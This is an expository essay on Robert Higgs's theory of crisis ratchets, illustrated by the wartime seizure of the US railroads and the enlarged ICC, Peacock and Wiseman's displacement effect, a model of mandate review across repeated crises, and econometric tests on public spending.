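# Crisis ratchets: how emergencies expand the authority of states and international bodies

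## What a crisis ratchet is

A crisis ratchet occurs when authority expands during a crisis and then recedes only in part, remaining greater than it would have been without the crisis. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued in the 1980s that the two world wars and the Great Depression left the US federal government with wider powers than ordinary peacetime pressures would have produced.

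The railroads in the First World War are one of his cases. Private companies owned and ran them, and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal regulator dating from 1887, could hold their rates to a "just and reasonable" level. In August 1916 Congress added a clause to an army spending act letting the president take over transport systems in wartime. The railroads struggled to handle war traffic the next year, and on December 26, 1917, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the seizure of the whole network, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* (2021). A new agency, the United States Railroad Administration, ran it. In 1918 Congress promised to return the railroads to their owners within 21 months of a peace treaty.

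By early 1920 the Senate had still not ratified a peace treaty, so Congress had to end federal control by a separate law. The president gave up control of the railroads at 12.01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, as the *Transportation Act of 1920* required. But the act left intact his power to seize transport in a future war, and it widened the powers of the ICC. The commission could now set minimum rates as well as maximum ones. Companies needed its permission to build or abandon a line, and had to pay it half of whatever they earned above 6 percent of the value of their property. If the commission thought that a shortage of cars or some other emergency required immediate action, it could direct the use of any company's cars without notice or a hearing.

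Higgs claims that this sequence was typical of American crises in the twentieth century: authority jumped, fell a long way, and settled at a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis. He describes World War I this way in *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), an essay published by the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education. By the end of 1920, the government had scrapped most of its wartime controls, including the Food Administration and the War Industries Board, but some emergency powers passed to the State, Labor and Treasury departments, and the Espionage Act remained law. Higgs opposes big government, and his choice of examples reflects that, but readers can test the pattern without sharing his politics. He also does not claim that it holds without exception. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*,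 he complains about economists who reject the idea because it does not fit every country and period.

The claim matters for any body whose founders want it to keep a narrow mandate, because limits written in calm times protect little if the body gains a power in each emergency and loses only part of it afterward. This includes a proposed AI enforcer, a body run by people, AI systems or both that would enforce a small set of rules about advanced AI.

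### Principals, agents and mandates

Political scientists use the term "principal" for whoever grants authority and can in theory withdraw it, such as a legislature or the member states of an international organization. The agent is the body that receives the authority and acts for the principal, and its mandate is the set of tasks and powers it has formally received. Büthe (2007), in a review of the book *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, gives the editors' definition of delegation as a revocable "grant of authority" from one or more principals to an agent.

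In the railroad case, Congress was the principal, and the president, the Railroad Administration and the ICC were its agents. The handover of March 1920 was a rollback, the later removal or restriction of a power gained in a crisis, and it shows that the grant was revocable. The powers that remained did so because Congress wrote them into a new law. A ratchet therefore need not involve an agent that defies its principal or keeps power unlawfully. The principal may decide to take back less than it gave, and it may have good reasons. The result is a ratchet whether or not keeping those powers was wise.

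The case also shows why following one agency alone can mislead. According to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*, the Railroad Administration stopped running trains in 1920 and then only settled accounts until the government abolished it in 1939. A study of that agency would find an almost complete rollback and miss the lasting gain, which went to the ICC.

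### Size and scope

A body's size is the money and staff it uses, and its scope is the range of matters on which it can decide or compel. In Higgs's standard illustration, a government that raises more soldiers by paying volunteers out of taxes grows in size but not in scope, since it already had the authority to tax and to hire. If it drafts them, or commandeers steel instead of buying it, it also grows in scope, because it now decides things that its citizens used to decide.

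A government's scope and its spending can grow years apart. In his encyclopedia entry *Government Growth*, Higgs cites the Social Security Act of 1935, which widened the scope of the federal government at once but took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending. He adds that governments may to some extent substitute one kind of growth for the other. He also treats power, the capacity to use coercive force, as a third dimension. Some authority costs nothing while it is unused. During the First World War, Congress empowered the president to regulate dealings in gold and foreign exchange, a power that would not have shown up in any budget figure in the 1920s. In March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt relied on that wartime statute to close the country's banks.

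Higgs is right that a fall in spending after a crisis does not show that scope has fallen too. But scope has no agreed unit, so claims about it are much harder to refute than claims about dollars or employees. Anyone who switches from spending to scope whenever the spending figures don't show a ratchet makes the theory untestable. Researchers can avoid this by naming the particular power, identifying who held it before and after the crisis, and looking for the law or decision that kept it in place.

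### Five stages and four conditions

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, drew the pattern as a line on a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of an ideal index of government on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is therefore the growth rate. Higgs calls what the index measures the "true" size of government, though he means its scope, or effective authority over economic decisions.

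The line passes through five stages. In precrisis normality, government grows at some steady rate. In the expansion it shoots up, and in maturity it stays near its peak. Retrenchment brings it down again, and in postcrisis normality steady growth resumes. For simplicity Higgs draws the same growth rate before and after the crisis, a flat peak, and a retrenchment about as fast as the expansion. He concedes that all of these are empirically suspect and says that nothing in his argument depends on them. He does insist on four conditions:

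1. Authority rises suddenly to a point far above its precrisis level.
2. It later falls to a point far below its peak.
3. When the fall ends, it still stands above the level that it would have reached by that date if the precrisis growth rate had continued.
4. It stays above that continued line for an indefinitely long time, presumably until another crisis arrives.

Higgs requires a genuine retrenchment after the crisis, so a list of agencies closed and controls lifted after a war is no objection to his account. His own histories are full of such lists. He calls it critical that a gap lasts between the actual size of government and the size it would have reached without the crisis. If that gap eventually closes, the whole episode was transitory.

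In his 1985 article, Higgs defines the pattern without trying to prove it. He assumes that American government grew in this way and refers readers to his book *Crisis and Leviathan* for the evidence. He has separate hypotheses about why authority jumps in a crisis and why some of the increase remains. Whether the pattern appears in public spending is another question, which has been tested statistically.

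### The no-crisis path

The last two conditions compare authority with the no-crisis path, the estimated course it would have taken had the crisis not happened. Comparing the level after a crisis with the level before it would be misleading, because in a growing government the later level is nearly always higher.

If a hypothetical index of a government's authority starts at 100 and grows 2 percent a year, it will reach 110.4 after five years without a crisis. Suppose a crisis pushes the index to a peak of 150, and it then falls to 125 by the end of the fifth year. This is a ratchet, because the index is 14.6 points higher than it would have been without the crisis. If it fell to 108 instead, there would be no ratchet, because the index would be higher than before the crisis but lower than it would have been without one.

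What happens next depends on growth after the crisis:

| Year | No crisis | Falls to 125, then grows 2% | Falls to 125, then grows 1% | Falls to 108, then grows 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110.4 | 125 | 125 | 108 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 138.0 | 131.4 | 119.2 |
| 18 | 142.8 | 161.7 | 142.3 | 139.7 |
| 25 | 164.1 | 185.7 | 152.5 | 160.5 |

If growth returns to 2 percent, the index stays about 13 percent above the no-crisis path permanently. If growth is only 1 percent, the ratchet is temporary, because the no-crisis path catches up by roughly 1 percent a year and closes the gap between 125 and 110.4 in about 13 years. An observer would then see a clear ratchet in year 10 but, in year 25, a government smaller than it would have been without the crisis.

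Nobody observes the no-crisis path. The example gives its growth rate as 2 percent, but in a real case someone has to estimate it, and whether there appears to be a ratchet can depend on that estimate. If the underlying growth rate in the example had been above 4.6 percent, a fall to 125 would have left no ratchet. But Higgs raises the possibility that crises sustain the long-run growth of government, for instance by accustoming citizens to high taxes. If so, the true no-crisis path is flatter than the precrisis trend, and the gap is wider than it looks.

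Congress had already strengthened the ICC in 1906 and 1910, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mann-Elkins Act*. In 1916, before the wartime takeover of the railroads, a congressional committee began to investigate the industry's problems, though it suspended its work after a few months, according to Martorelli (2024) in the magazine *Financial History*. So the ICC would probably have gained some new powers by the early 1920s without the war, but it is hard to say how many, or whether they would have included the emergency ones. It seems fair to call the railroads a likely ratchet of unknown size.

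A second crisis makes the estimate harder still. Roosevelt took office in March 1933, in the depths of the Depression, and federal authority began to climb again. That was thirteen years after March 1920, so a gap left by the war would only just have closed if it shrank at the pace in the example, and would still have been open if it shrank any more slowly. It may therefore be impossible to tell a permanent ratchet from a slow-fading one in American history between 1917 and 1945.

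### Steady growth and mission creep

Government can also grow for decades without emergencies. Higgs accepts this, and says his ratchet is compatible with any account of the slow forces that enlarge the state. Figures in his encyclopedia entry show how strong those forces can be. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of GDP in Britain, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars. By 1996 it had reached 43 percent in Britain and 64 percent in Sweden. The largest part of Sweden's rise came between 1960 and 1980, in peacetime. Long-term growth in government is therefore poor evidence of a ratchet unless the jumps coincide with crises and part of each jump remains afterward.

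Mission creep is the gradual growth of a body's activities beyond its original mandate. Journalists coined the phrase in 1993 for the United Nations operation in Somalia. Mission creep needs no crisis and often no formal decision, since a body may take on one adjacent task after another while the principals that gave it its mandate pay little attention. A ratchet, by contrast, begins with a datable crisis and usually with an open grant of new powers. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen uses the term "authority leap" for an abrupt and open expansion of an international body's powers that is justified by an emergency. The term covers only the expansion. If the body's principals later reverse the leap in full, it is not a ratchet.

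A principal worried about creep needs to watch the agent's everyday conduct, while one worried about a ratchet needs to specify, when it grants an emergency power, how and when that power will end. Some cases call for both. According to FEE's essay, the War Finance Corporation, a wartime lending agency, outlived the war and turned to subsidizing exporters and farmers until the mid-1920s. The corporation existed because of the war, but its work for farmers was a new task it took up in peacetime.

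## Why authority grows in a crisis and why some of it stays

The War Finance Corporation was justified by the First World War but kept lending after it ended, and the Interstate Commerce Commission had more power after the war than in 1916. Higgs tries to explain why authority jumps in an emergency and why governments then give back only part of it.

Most people accept that a government grows in wartime because the country needs more soldiers, steel and ships. Higgs also asks why the government drafts soldiers and commandeers steel when it could pay for both out of taxes. The survival of the new authority after the emergency needs a separate explanation, because by then voters have had time to learn about the burdens it placed on them.

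### Public demand and official freedom

Higgs argues that in an emergency, people want the government to act at once. Few people outside government know enough about the danger to judge a plan or propose another, and there seems to be no time for consultation. So citizens ask for more action and less research and debate. Felix Frankfurter, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, complained in 1932, a year before the first New Deal laws, that officials were hurriedly concocting one emergency measure after another and that people dismissed any plea for deliberation as "obstructive or doctrinaire or both".

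Officials who face less scrutiny are freer to follow their own preferences. Higgs borrows this point from the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who held that officials in a democracy often act on their own views even when the public disagrees. Many economic models of politics exclude that possibility because they treat officials as carrying out the wishes of the typical voter or the best-organized lobby. Higgs does not assume that officials are selfish. An official with a sincere but unusual idea of the public interest gains the same freedom in an emergency as one who wants a bigger department.

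The seizure of the railroads only partly fits this account. Wilson acted alone in December 1917, but he relied on a clause Congress had passed sixteen months earlier, before the United States entered the war. Some of the freedom officials have in an emergency comes from earlier statutes rather than from deference during the crisis.

Officials' greater freedom to act also does not explain why they get what they need by command, since they could instead raise taxes and buy it. Higgs argues that even a popular war loses support as casualties and taxes mount, and a government that pushes its citizens too far may lose both the policy and office. But citizens react only to burdens they notice. Taxes are easy to notice, because everyone has a tax bill and anyone can look up the government's total revenue. A government with an expensive policy therefore has a reason to impose burdens in forms other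 than money.

### How command hides costs

A military draft shows how a government can keep part of a policy's cost out of its budget. Suppose a government needs one million soldiers for a year and would have to offer $40,000 each to attract that many volunteers. The volunteer army would cost $40 billion, all of it in the budget. If the government instead conscripts a million people and pays them $15,000 each, the budget shows a cost of $15 billion. The conscripts bear the other $25 billion, because each serves for $25,000 less than the market wage. In effect, each pays a $25,000 tax that isn't recorded as one. Spread over 100 million taxpayers, the same $25 billion would come to $250 each.

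The $25 billion is the cost moved off the budget, but the conscripts themselves might value their total loss at less or more than that. A draft lottery takes people regardless of the pay they would have accepted. Someone who would have served for $20,000 loses only $5,000 by his own reckoning, while someone who would have refused anything under $60,000 loses $45,000 and would not have joined a volunteer army.

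Governments can do the same with goods. If officials cap the price of steel and order the mills to fill military orders first, the government pays less for steel than it would in an open market. The mills lose revenue, and builders who cannot get steel at any price lose projects, but nobody adds up these losses. Higgs also cites the economist Murray Weidenbaum on government contracts. During the New Deal and the Second World War, federal officials began to write social and economic aims into their purchasing rules. The practice seemed to cost nothing because it required no extra appropriation, and it outlived the emergencies by decades.

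The draft makes the arithmetic clear, but it is a poor example of concealment, because conscripts and their families know what they earn. A government may get away with a draft because the people who bear the cost are young and have little political weight. Higgs allows for this as one of three reasons why a government might succeed in taking what people would not sell: its force may leave them helpless, the burden may fall on the politically weak, or the costs may be hidden even from influential people who share them. He finds helplessness the least plausible in a democracy and concealment the most, but he gives little evidence for that ranking, and it looks wrong for the draft. Concealment is more convincing for price controls and official priorities, because the people who lose from them often cannot tell how much they have lost.

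A government can also hide costs without any new authority. It can borrow, print money, or have employers withhold income tax before workers see their wages. Economists study such methods under the name "fiscal illusion", and Higgs says they make government bigger without widening its scope. So a wish to hide costs cannot by itself explain why a government commands resources instead of borrowing. The methods may work together, because printing money raises prices, which people notice, and price controls then hide the increase.

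### Do emergencies require compulsion?

On the rival view, governments start directing the economy themselves because markets cannot supply what the crisis requires. Prices shift resources too slowly when survival is at stake. No firm wants to retool for a war that may end next year, and some projects need more capital than private investors can raise.

Higgs points out that the economy has produced whatever a government obtains by command, so no technical obstacle stops the government from buying it instead. But he grants that the owners of the labor, factories and materials might not supply them willingly at a price the government could pay, because taxes cannot take the income that people need to stay alive. If national income is 100 and subsistence takes 40, the government can raise at most 60, and full payment to every soldier and investor for the risks they run might come to 70. In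 that case, Higgs says, the government values its policy more than its citizens do, and it takes from them what they would not have sold.

Neither part of this reply is fully convincing. The tanks that factories built under orders in 1942 show that the economy could make them that way, but not that it would have made as many as quickly in response to prices. Higgs could answer that a high enough price also gets tanks built quickly, and perhaps it does, but output under orders cannot settle that question.

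Higgs's inference about what citizens value is weaker still, because defense protects people whether or not they contribute to it. A man may think a war worth fighting and vote for a draft that applies to everyone, including him, yet refuse to enlist at any ordinary wage because one more soldier will not change the outcome. His refusal shows only that he would want more pay to volunteer while others stay home. Economists use the same reasoning to justify taxes, so Higgs cannot easily reject it while proposing a tax-financed volunteer army instead.

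The Adamson Act of 1916 is better evidence for Higgs, because neither speed nor scale was an obstacle to using public money. The unions of railroad operating workers had threatened a national strike, and Congress passed the act at Wilson's urging. It was nominally an eight-hour law, but in effect it raised wages on interstate railroads without letting the companies charge more to cover them. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in *Wilson v. New* (1917). Justice Mahlon Pitney, dissenting, said that if the emergency required it, Congress might have paid the trainmen out of public money. Congress could have voted the money as quickly as it voted the wage increase, so urgency does not explain its choice. A wish to conceal the cost might explain it, but members of Congress may just have thought that the railroads ought to pay, and the railroads certainly knew what the law cost them.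 Higgs himself leaves open whether Wilson or anyone in Congress considered paying from the Treasury, and he offers cost concealment as a hypothesis for historians to check in the archives.

Necessity and concealment probably each explain some emergency powers. Necessity seems to better explain the rapid conversion of factories, while concealment seems to better explain purchasing rules and some price controls. A historian can tell them apart in a particular case by checking whether the government could have bought the same result in time, and whether anybody proposed doing so.

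### Agencies and their clients

The most common explanation for why authority survives a crisis is that agencies defend themselves. Their staff want to keep their jobs, and the people they serve want the service to continue. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that an agency also employs most of the experts on its own program, so any inquiry into whether the program works will rely mainly on the people who run it.

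Emergency programs also tend to survive because their benefits go to a few people while their costs are spread over many. Suppose a wartime program gives 10,000 clients $1,000 a year each, at a total cost of $10 million spread over ten million taxpayers. Ending it would save each taxpayer $1 a year but take $1,000 from each client, so only the clients will write to their representatives about it.

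New York City's rent controls, which Higgs mentions in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, date from the Second World War. A tenant in a controlled apartment benefits every month and knows whom to blame if the control ends. But a newcomer who cannot find an apartment because sitting tenants have good reason to stay may never connect the problem with a wartime measure.

Higgs accepts all this but thinks it explains too little. Much of the authority governments gained in the twentieth century did not belong to any bureau. Judges changed how they read the Constitution, and Congress placed duties directly on firms and workers. The example of the railroads supports his view, because the lasting gain in authority went to the ICC, not to the agency that had run them during the war.

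He also doubts that the people who pay would stay ignorant or passive for decades, since an ambitious politician could make a name by exposing the waste, as Senator William Proxmire did with his Golden Fleece Awards. When no politician attacks a well-known subsidy, Higgs infers that politicians expect to gain no votes by attacking it, probably because most people approve of the policy or do not mind it.

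That inference is premature, because the agency explanation also predicts silence. A taxpayer who dislikes a program but pays only a dollar a year for it will not change his vote over it, so a politician who attacks the program will gain nothing even when most people agree with him.

Higgs has a better argument, based on how people treat established policies. George Shultz and Kenneth Dam, writing about tax reform, observed that interest groups are more effective at defending a tax break than they were at campaigning for it. Voters, too, may put up with an existing program that they would have rejected as a proposal. An emergency turns many proposals into programs within weeks, before opponents can defeat them. Opponents then have to win a vote to remove a program, whereas earlier they only had to block its adoption.

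### Statutes and court precedents

A statute without an expiry date stays in force until someone repeals it. In the United States, repeal takes a majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A power that had majority support for one week in a crisis can therefore survive long after that support has gone, even if no agency or clients defend it. Congress had little reason, for instance, to spend time repealing the wartime power over gold that Roosevelt used in 1933.

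Court rulings persist by lowering the legal risk of the next emergency measure, though they rarely give an agency anything to do. In 1934 the Supreme Court had to decide whether Minnesota could postpone mortgage foreclosures during the Depression, although the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes drew on *Wilson v. New*, the ruling that had upheld the Adamson Act, for the principle that an emergency does not create power but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power". The Court upheld the Minnesota law. Four justices dissented and predicted that such encroachments on contracts would advance gradually but constantly.

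Higgs thinks events proved the dissenters right, but he suggests checking this by tracing how often, and in what kinds of cases, later courts cited the ruling. Courts also take powers away. In 1935, a year after the Minnesota case, the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, one of the main emergency laws of the New Deal.

The labor provisions of that act show how an emergency measure can return after it lapses. In 1918 Wilson created the War Labor Board by executive order to prevent strikes in war industries. The board supported workers' right to join unions and to bargain through representatives they chose, and it opposed firing workers for union membership. It closed soon after the war, but in 1933 Congress put almost the same rights into the National Industrial Recovery Act. After the Court struck down that act, Senator Robert Wagner had the rights enacted again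 in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935.

Higgs says the near-identical wording is no coincidence, and he is surely right that the drafters of the 1930s copied from 1918. But Congress might still have passed a labor law without the war. The episode also differs from Higgs's ratchet, in which authority stays above its no-crisis path, because little authority remained for much of the 1920s. The war left a tested text, which made the authority easier to rebuild when another emergency came.

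### Tolerance of higher taxes

British government spending fell after each world war but settled well above its prewar level. In *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, the economists Peacock and Wiseman (1961) attributed this to a "displacement effect", in which upheavals increase the amount of tax people will tolerate, allowing spending to stay higher afterward.

Their argument starts from an inconsistency in what voters want. People judge which public services are desirable separately from how much tax is reasonable, and nothing forces the two judgments to agree. Suppose they would like services that cost 14 percent of national income but will accept taxes of only 10 percent. In quiet times the government can spend about 10 percent, and its spending grows roughly in step with national income. A war then pushes taxes to 30 percent, which people accept because the alternative is defeat.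 When peace returns, they want lower taxes but may now tolerate 18 percent. The government can cut taxes by more than a third and still pay for all the services it could not afford before the war.

The percentages are invented, but Peacock and Wiseman thought something similar had happened in Britain. The 1950 budget imposed a tax burden that no prewar government or electorate would have considered, but nobody seriously argued for a return to prewar levels.

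Wars also raise later spending for reasons unrelated to people's tolerance for tax. A government has to pay war pensions and interest on its war debt. It may also have taken over services that private charities used to finance and cannot easily hand them back. Pension costs eventually fall as the pensioners die, whereas a government can spend the extra tax that people now tolerate on anything. Peacock and Wiseman therefore proposed checking first whether pensions, debt and similar commitments explain the whole rise after a war, and attributing only the remainder to changed attitudes.

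They noticed a related shift from local to central government. The central government runs a war, so it collects the new taxes, and people who would normally defend local independence give way. Once the shift has happened, making it permanent is easier. Their example is the transfer of British hospital services from local governments to an independent authority after the Second World War. The transfer changed who could make decisions, which would have mattered even if the hospitals had cost no more than before.

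Peacock and Wiseman did not think that upheavals alone explained the growth of government, or that displacement had to be upward. If it were always upward, the state would end up controlling the whole economy, and people might revolt against that prospect and push spending down.

They also observed that British spending was growing so fast just before the First World War that, at the same pace, the government's share of national output in 1955 would have been about what it actually was. If that pace shows how spending would have grown without a crisis, British spending showed no ratchet by 1955, which is awkward for anyone who uses their work to support Higgs. They set the point aside because nobody can know what would have happened without the wars. Their own claim is mainly about why spending rose in jumps and settled on plateaus, which does not depend on that estimate, whereas a claim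 that the wars left spending permanently higher does. The tolerance of taxes also does little to explain why powers that cost almost nothing, such as the power over gold, survive.

### Ideological learning

Higgs puts most weight on changes in ideology, which here means how much government authority over the economy people want or will tolerate. A government can close its wartime agencies and repeal its wartime laws, and the country may look much as it did before, but the government cannot undo its citizens' experience of living under the controls.

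He compares ideological change with technical change. Firms that use a lot of machinery learn mostly how to improve machinery, which gives them a reason to use still more of it. Similarly, a country that replaces markets with controls learns how to run controls. Officials improve their information and settle disputes between departments, so the controls become less irritating. People learn little about how to make markets work better because they use them less.

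Citizens also compare life under emergency controls with the warnings they had heard. The government decides which manufacturers get aluminum and rubber, but elections take place on schedule and newspapers stay in private hands. Conservatives who predicted that one control would lead to tyranny lose credibility. Some people build careers in the new agencies or profit in favored industries, and they come to see the system more favorably. Official propaganda encourages the same view. This change of opinion can be reasonable, because some people may have learned, correctly, that a particular control does less harm than they had feared.

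Higgs's main examples are suggestive. President Grover Cleveland kept the country on the gold standard in the 1890s, though doing so badly damaged him politically. Roosevelt took it off permanently in 1933 and 1934. Higgs hypothesizes that many influential people accepted this more readily because they had already seen the government restrict dealings in gold during the First World War. He also quotes the historian Richard Polenberg, who wrote that large numbers of businessmen refused before 1941 to concede that industrial unions were permanent, but that many more had resigned themselves to collective bargaining by 1945.

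In both cases something else could have changed people's minds. Falling prices and failing banks gave politicians a strong reason to abandon gold whether or not they remembered 1917. Employers who had dealt with unions for years under the National Labor Relations Act might have resigned themselves to bargaining even without a war. In 1985 Higgs proposed, as future work, searching private papers and congressional debates to see whether anyone in 1933 appealed to the wartime experience, which would be a fair test.

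Ideology is also hard to measure. Nobody observes it directly, so it tends to enter the explanation as whatever self-interest doesn't account for. Higgs admits the danger of merely giving a name to our ignorance, and he suggests looking for independent signs of ideology, such as changes in the rhetoric and symbols of opinion leaders. But leaders may change their rhetoric because policy has changed, which would make the rhetoric a result of the ratchet rather than its cause.

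Experience can also turn people against controls. Higgs concedes that conservatives may win converts by pointing to wartime abuses, and he leaves historians to find out which lesson prevailed in the United States. In a later post for the Independent Institute, he still called it a challenge for historians and social scientists to say precisely how emergency "experiments" enter the life of a society. Ideology may well be the most important mechanism, but Higgs has the least direct evidence for it.

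Researchers may be able to tell these mechanisms apart because they leave different traces. If clients matter most, programs with a few large beneficiaries should outlast programs that spread their benefits thinly. If the law matters most, powers should survive even when nobody uses or defends them. If a higher tolerance for taxes matters most, there should be new civilian spending beyond pensions and debt. If ideology matters most, governments should respond to a second crisis faster and more forcefully than to a similar first one, even in fields where the first crisis left no agency or statute.

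### Samuels's objection and the 2025 extensions

In a more basic objection, the economist Warren Samuels argued that Higgs relies on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, misunderstands how far economic command already extends, and neglects alternative explanations.

To Higgs, Minnesota's 1933 law postponing foreclosures expanded government authority over private contracts. But a foreclosure is also an act of government. A court orders it, and if the family will not leave, a sheriff removes them. On this view, Minnesota was already using force on behalf of lenders, and the law withheld some of that force for the benefit of borrowers. Whether government "grew" depends on whether one treats the earlier law as the natural baseline. Measuring the cost of the draft raises a similar difficulty, because the market wage used as the benchmark depends partly on existing law.

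Samuels's objection weakens Higgs's single index of government more than his histories. If the state always backs somebody, there may be no sensible way to add up its authority and say that the total rose by a tenth. But a historian can still say that after 1920 a railroad needed the ICC's permission to abandon a line and had not needed it before. The objection mostly rules out claims about the overall amount of coercion in a society, but not claims about a specific power like this one.

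In 2025 *The Independent Review*, a journal of the institute where Higgs is a senior fellow, published a symposium of four papers on his ratchet model. All four start from the model and apply it to new cases, so they extend its range more than they test it.

In *The Nuclear Ratchet*, Coyne and Hall adapt the model to overlapping crises, using the history of the American nuclear arsenal. The government built the bomb because it feared Nazi Germany, and before that expansion had ended, the Cold War with a nuclear Soviet Union gave it a reason to keep and multiply its weapons. Coyne and Hall also argue that ideology is part of the reason the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945 and began to reduce its stockpile in the mid-1960s. This is a useful correction to Higgs, whose examples mostly show beliefs shifting toward more government. However, the number of warheads measures size,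 and it can fall a long way while the authority to build and use them stays the same.

In *The China Ratchet*, Yonk and Stamm model two countries that frighten each other. When the United States expands its powers in response to China, the Chinese government treats the expansion as a crisis, and its response then becomes a new crisis for the United States. Neither government gets the quiet period in which it would normally retrench. This reasoning is plausible for any pair of rivals, but it strains the definition of a ratchet. If authority only grows, the pattern is an arms race, because a ratchet in Higgs's sense includes a real retrenchment after each crisis.

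In *Endogenous Ratcheting*, Novak (2025) combines two mechanisms that Higgs treats separately. She argues that people who gain from crisis measures mix self-interest with moral argument to keep their privileges. For instance, a manufacturer with an emergency contract will argue that the country has a duty to be prepared, and may well believe it. If she is right, researchers will find it hard to separate the effects of clients from those of ideology, since the clients help spread the ideology.

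Denkyirah and March see "early indications" of a ratchet in Operation Warp Speed, the partnership between the US government and private firms that brought three Covid-19 vaccines to the American market. One indication is that federal funding of the vaccines continued after the emergency ended. They are right to be cautious, because a government can spend more on vaccines without any new authority, and a few years are too short to show that the spending will stay above what it would have been without the crisis.

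### Why the form of review matters

Most of these explanations concern a single crisis. Over many crises, a body's mandate may grow slightly or vastly, and how much depends heavily on what its principal reviews afterward.

Suppose that each crisis adds one task to a body's original mandate, and that the principal always withdraws half of what it reviews. Withdrawing half a task might mean keeping the duty but removing some of the powers attached to it. If the principal reviews each new task only once, every crisis leaves half a task behind, so ten crises leave five. If it instead reviews all the added tasks after every crisis, the second crisis raises the total from 0.5 to 1.5, and the principal cuts it to 0.75. The third raises it to 1.75, and the principal cuts it to about 0.88.

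| Crises so far | Extra tasks if each is reviewed once | Extra tasks if all are reviewed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

After *n* crises, the first method leaves *n*/2 extra tasks, and the second leaves 1 − (1/2)^*n*, which is always less than one. The principal is equally strict in both cases. An observer who studied only the first crisis would see no difference between the methods, because both cut one task to half a task.

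The second method still produces a ratchet, since the body stays about one task above its original mandate, but the number of extra tasks stops growing once each review removes as many as each crisis adds. That number is higher when the principal is more lenient. If reviews withdraw a share *w* of all extra tasks, it levels off at (1 − *w*)/*w*, which is four tasks when the share is a fifth and nine when it is a tenth.

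Real principals are unlikely to treat old and new tasks alike. A twenty-year-old task has clients, judges may have relied on it, and most people have forgotten that it began as an emergency measure. If each review halves the newest task but removes only 10 percent of the older ones, the total now levels off at five. If reviews remove only 1 percent of the older tasks, it levels off at fifty, and over the first ten crises the body gains 4.8 tasks, almost as many as if nobody had reviewed the old ones. A review that formally covers every task may therefore achieve very little if it examines the old ones only briefly.

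The same distinction applies to sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A clause works like the single review if one renewal vote makes the power permanent, but it can work like the repeated one if legislators must vote again every few years and are willing to vote no.

Governments do sometimes give up old powers. Congress removed much of the federal control over railroads in 1980 and abolished the ICC in 1995, seventy-five years after the Transportation Act had enlarged it. In the model's terms, this was a large reduction in accumulated authority, but by then several other crises had added to federal authority.

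When reviews follow a fixed schedule, more frequent crises leave more extra tasks in place. If crises come ten years apart, a yearly review that removes about 7 percent of all extra tasks will halve them between crises, and the total before each new crisis will level off near one, as before. If crises come every five years, the total will level off at about 2.4 with the same yearly review.

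## Whether public spending shows the pattern

Economists usually test for the ratchet using public spending, because many governments have recorded it since the nineteenth century and all of it is measured in money. They divide spending by GDP so that inflation or economic growth does not by itself make the government look bigger.

Some studies look for a lasting jump, in which a war or depression pushes spending up and it never returns to its old path. This is Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect, and it is close to what Higgs describes. Others look for an asymmetry over the business cycle, in which each recession raises the spending share by more than the next expansion lowers it. In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2010) trace this idea to the economist Richard Bird, who argued in the early 1970s that governments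 take time to cut their plans when GDP falls. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner later blamed the asymmetry on Keynesian policy, which in theory has governments borrow in recessions and save in booms. They argued that the saving rarely happens because voters notice the benefits of spending more than the costs of deficits.

This kind of asymmetry can arise without an emergency law and gives nobody new authority. It could make a government much bigger over fifty years without anything Higgs would call a crisis, so evidence for it supports his theory only weakly.

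### Jumps after wars and depressions

*Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe 1993) examined US federal spending from 1800 onward and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression, which at first look like good evidence for Higgs. Holcombe then corrected for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last. Spending that changes slowly can stay high for years after a shock, so a simple test may wrongly indicate a permanent change.

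After these corrections, Holcombe could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression. Both were closely associated with a large increase in the trend growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century. He concluded that the ratchet theory is doubtful and that the real puzzle is why federal spending grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

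That is a serious objection to any claim about the Civil War. It is less damaging for the two crises that survived the corrections, because they may have caused the faster growth. Higgs raises that possibility himself, but one country with one change of trend cannot settle it. The correction for war spending is also debatable. After 1945 the United States kept a far larger peacetime military than it had in the 1930s, and taking out the cost of that military removes the most obvious remnant of the war from the data. Durevall and Henrekson leave military spending in, partly because governments do not set it independently of civilian spending.

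In *Persistence in Government Spending Fluctuations*, Goff (1998) found more support for the displacement effect in American data for 1889 to 1995. He studied how long the effect of a temporary spending shock lasts. Suppose a shock adds $10 billion to the budget, and a fixed fraction of the remaining increase carries over each year. If the fraction is 0.5, only $0.3 billion remains after five years. If it is 0.9, $5.9 billion remains after five years and $3.5 billion after ten. If it is 1, the whole increase is permanent. Goff's estimates, which came from more flexible models, showed strong persistence that increased over the century.

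Durevall and Henrekson have two objections. In a persistent series, cuts last as well as increases, so persistence explains growth only if the upward shocks are larger or more common, and Goff does not test whether they are. Most of his models also include only spending, so the persistence may come from something he left out, such as population growth. Both objections seem right. Goff shows that a jump in spending would tend to last, as a ratchet requires, but he does not show that crises push spending up more than they push it down.

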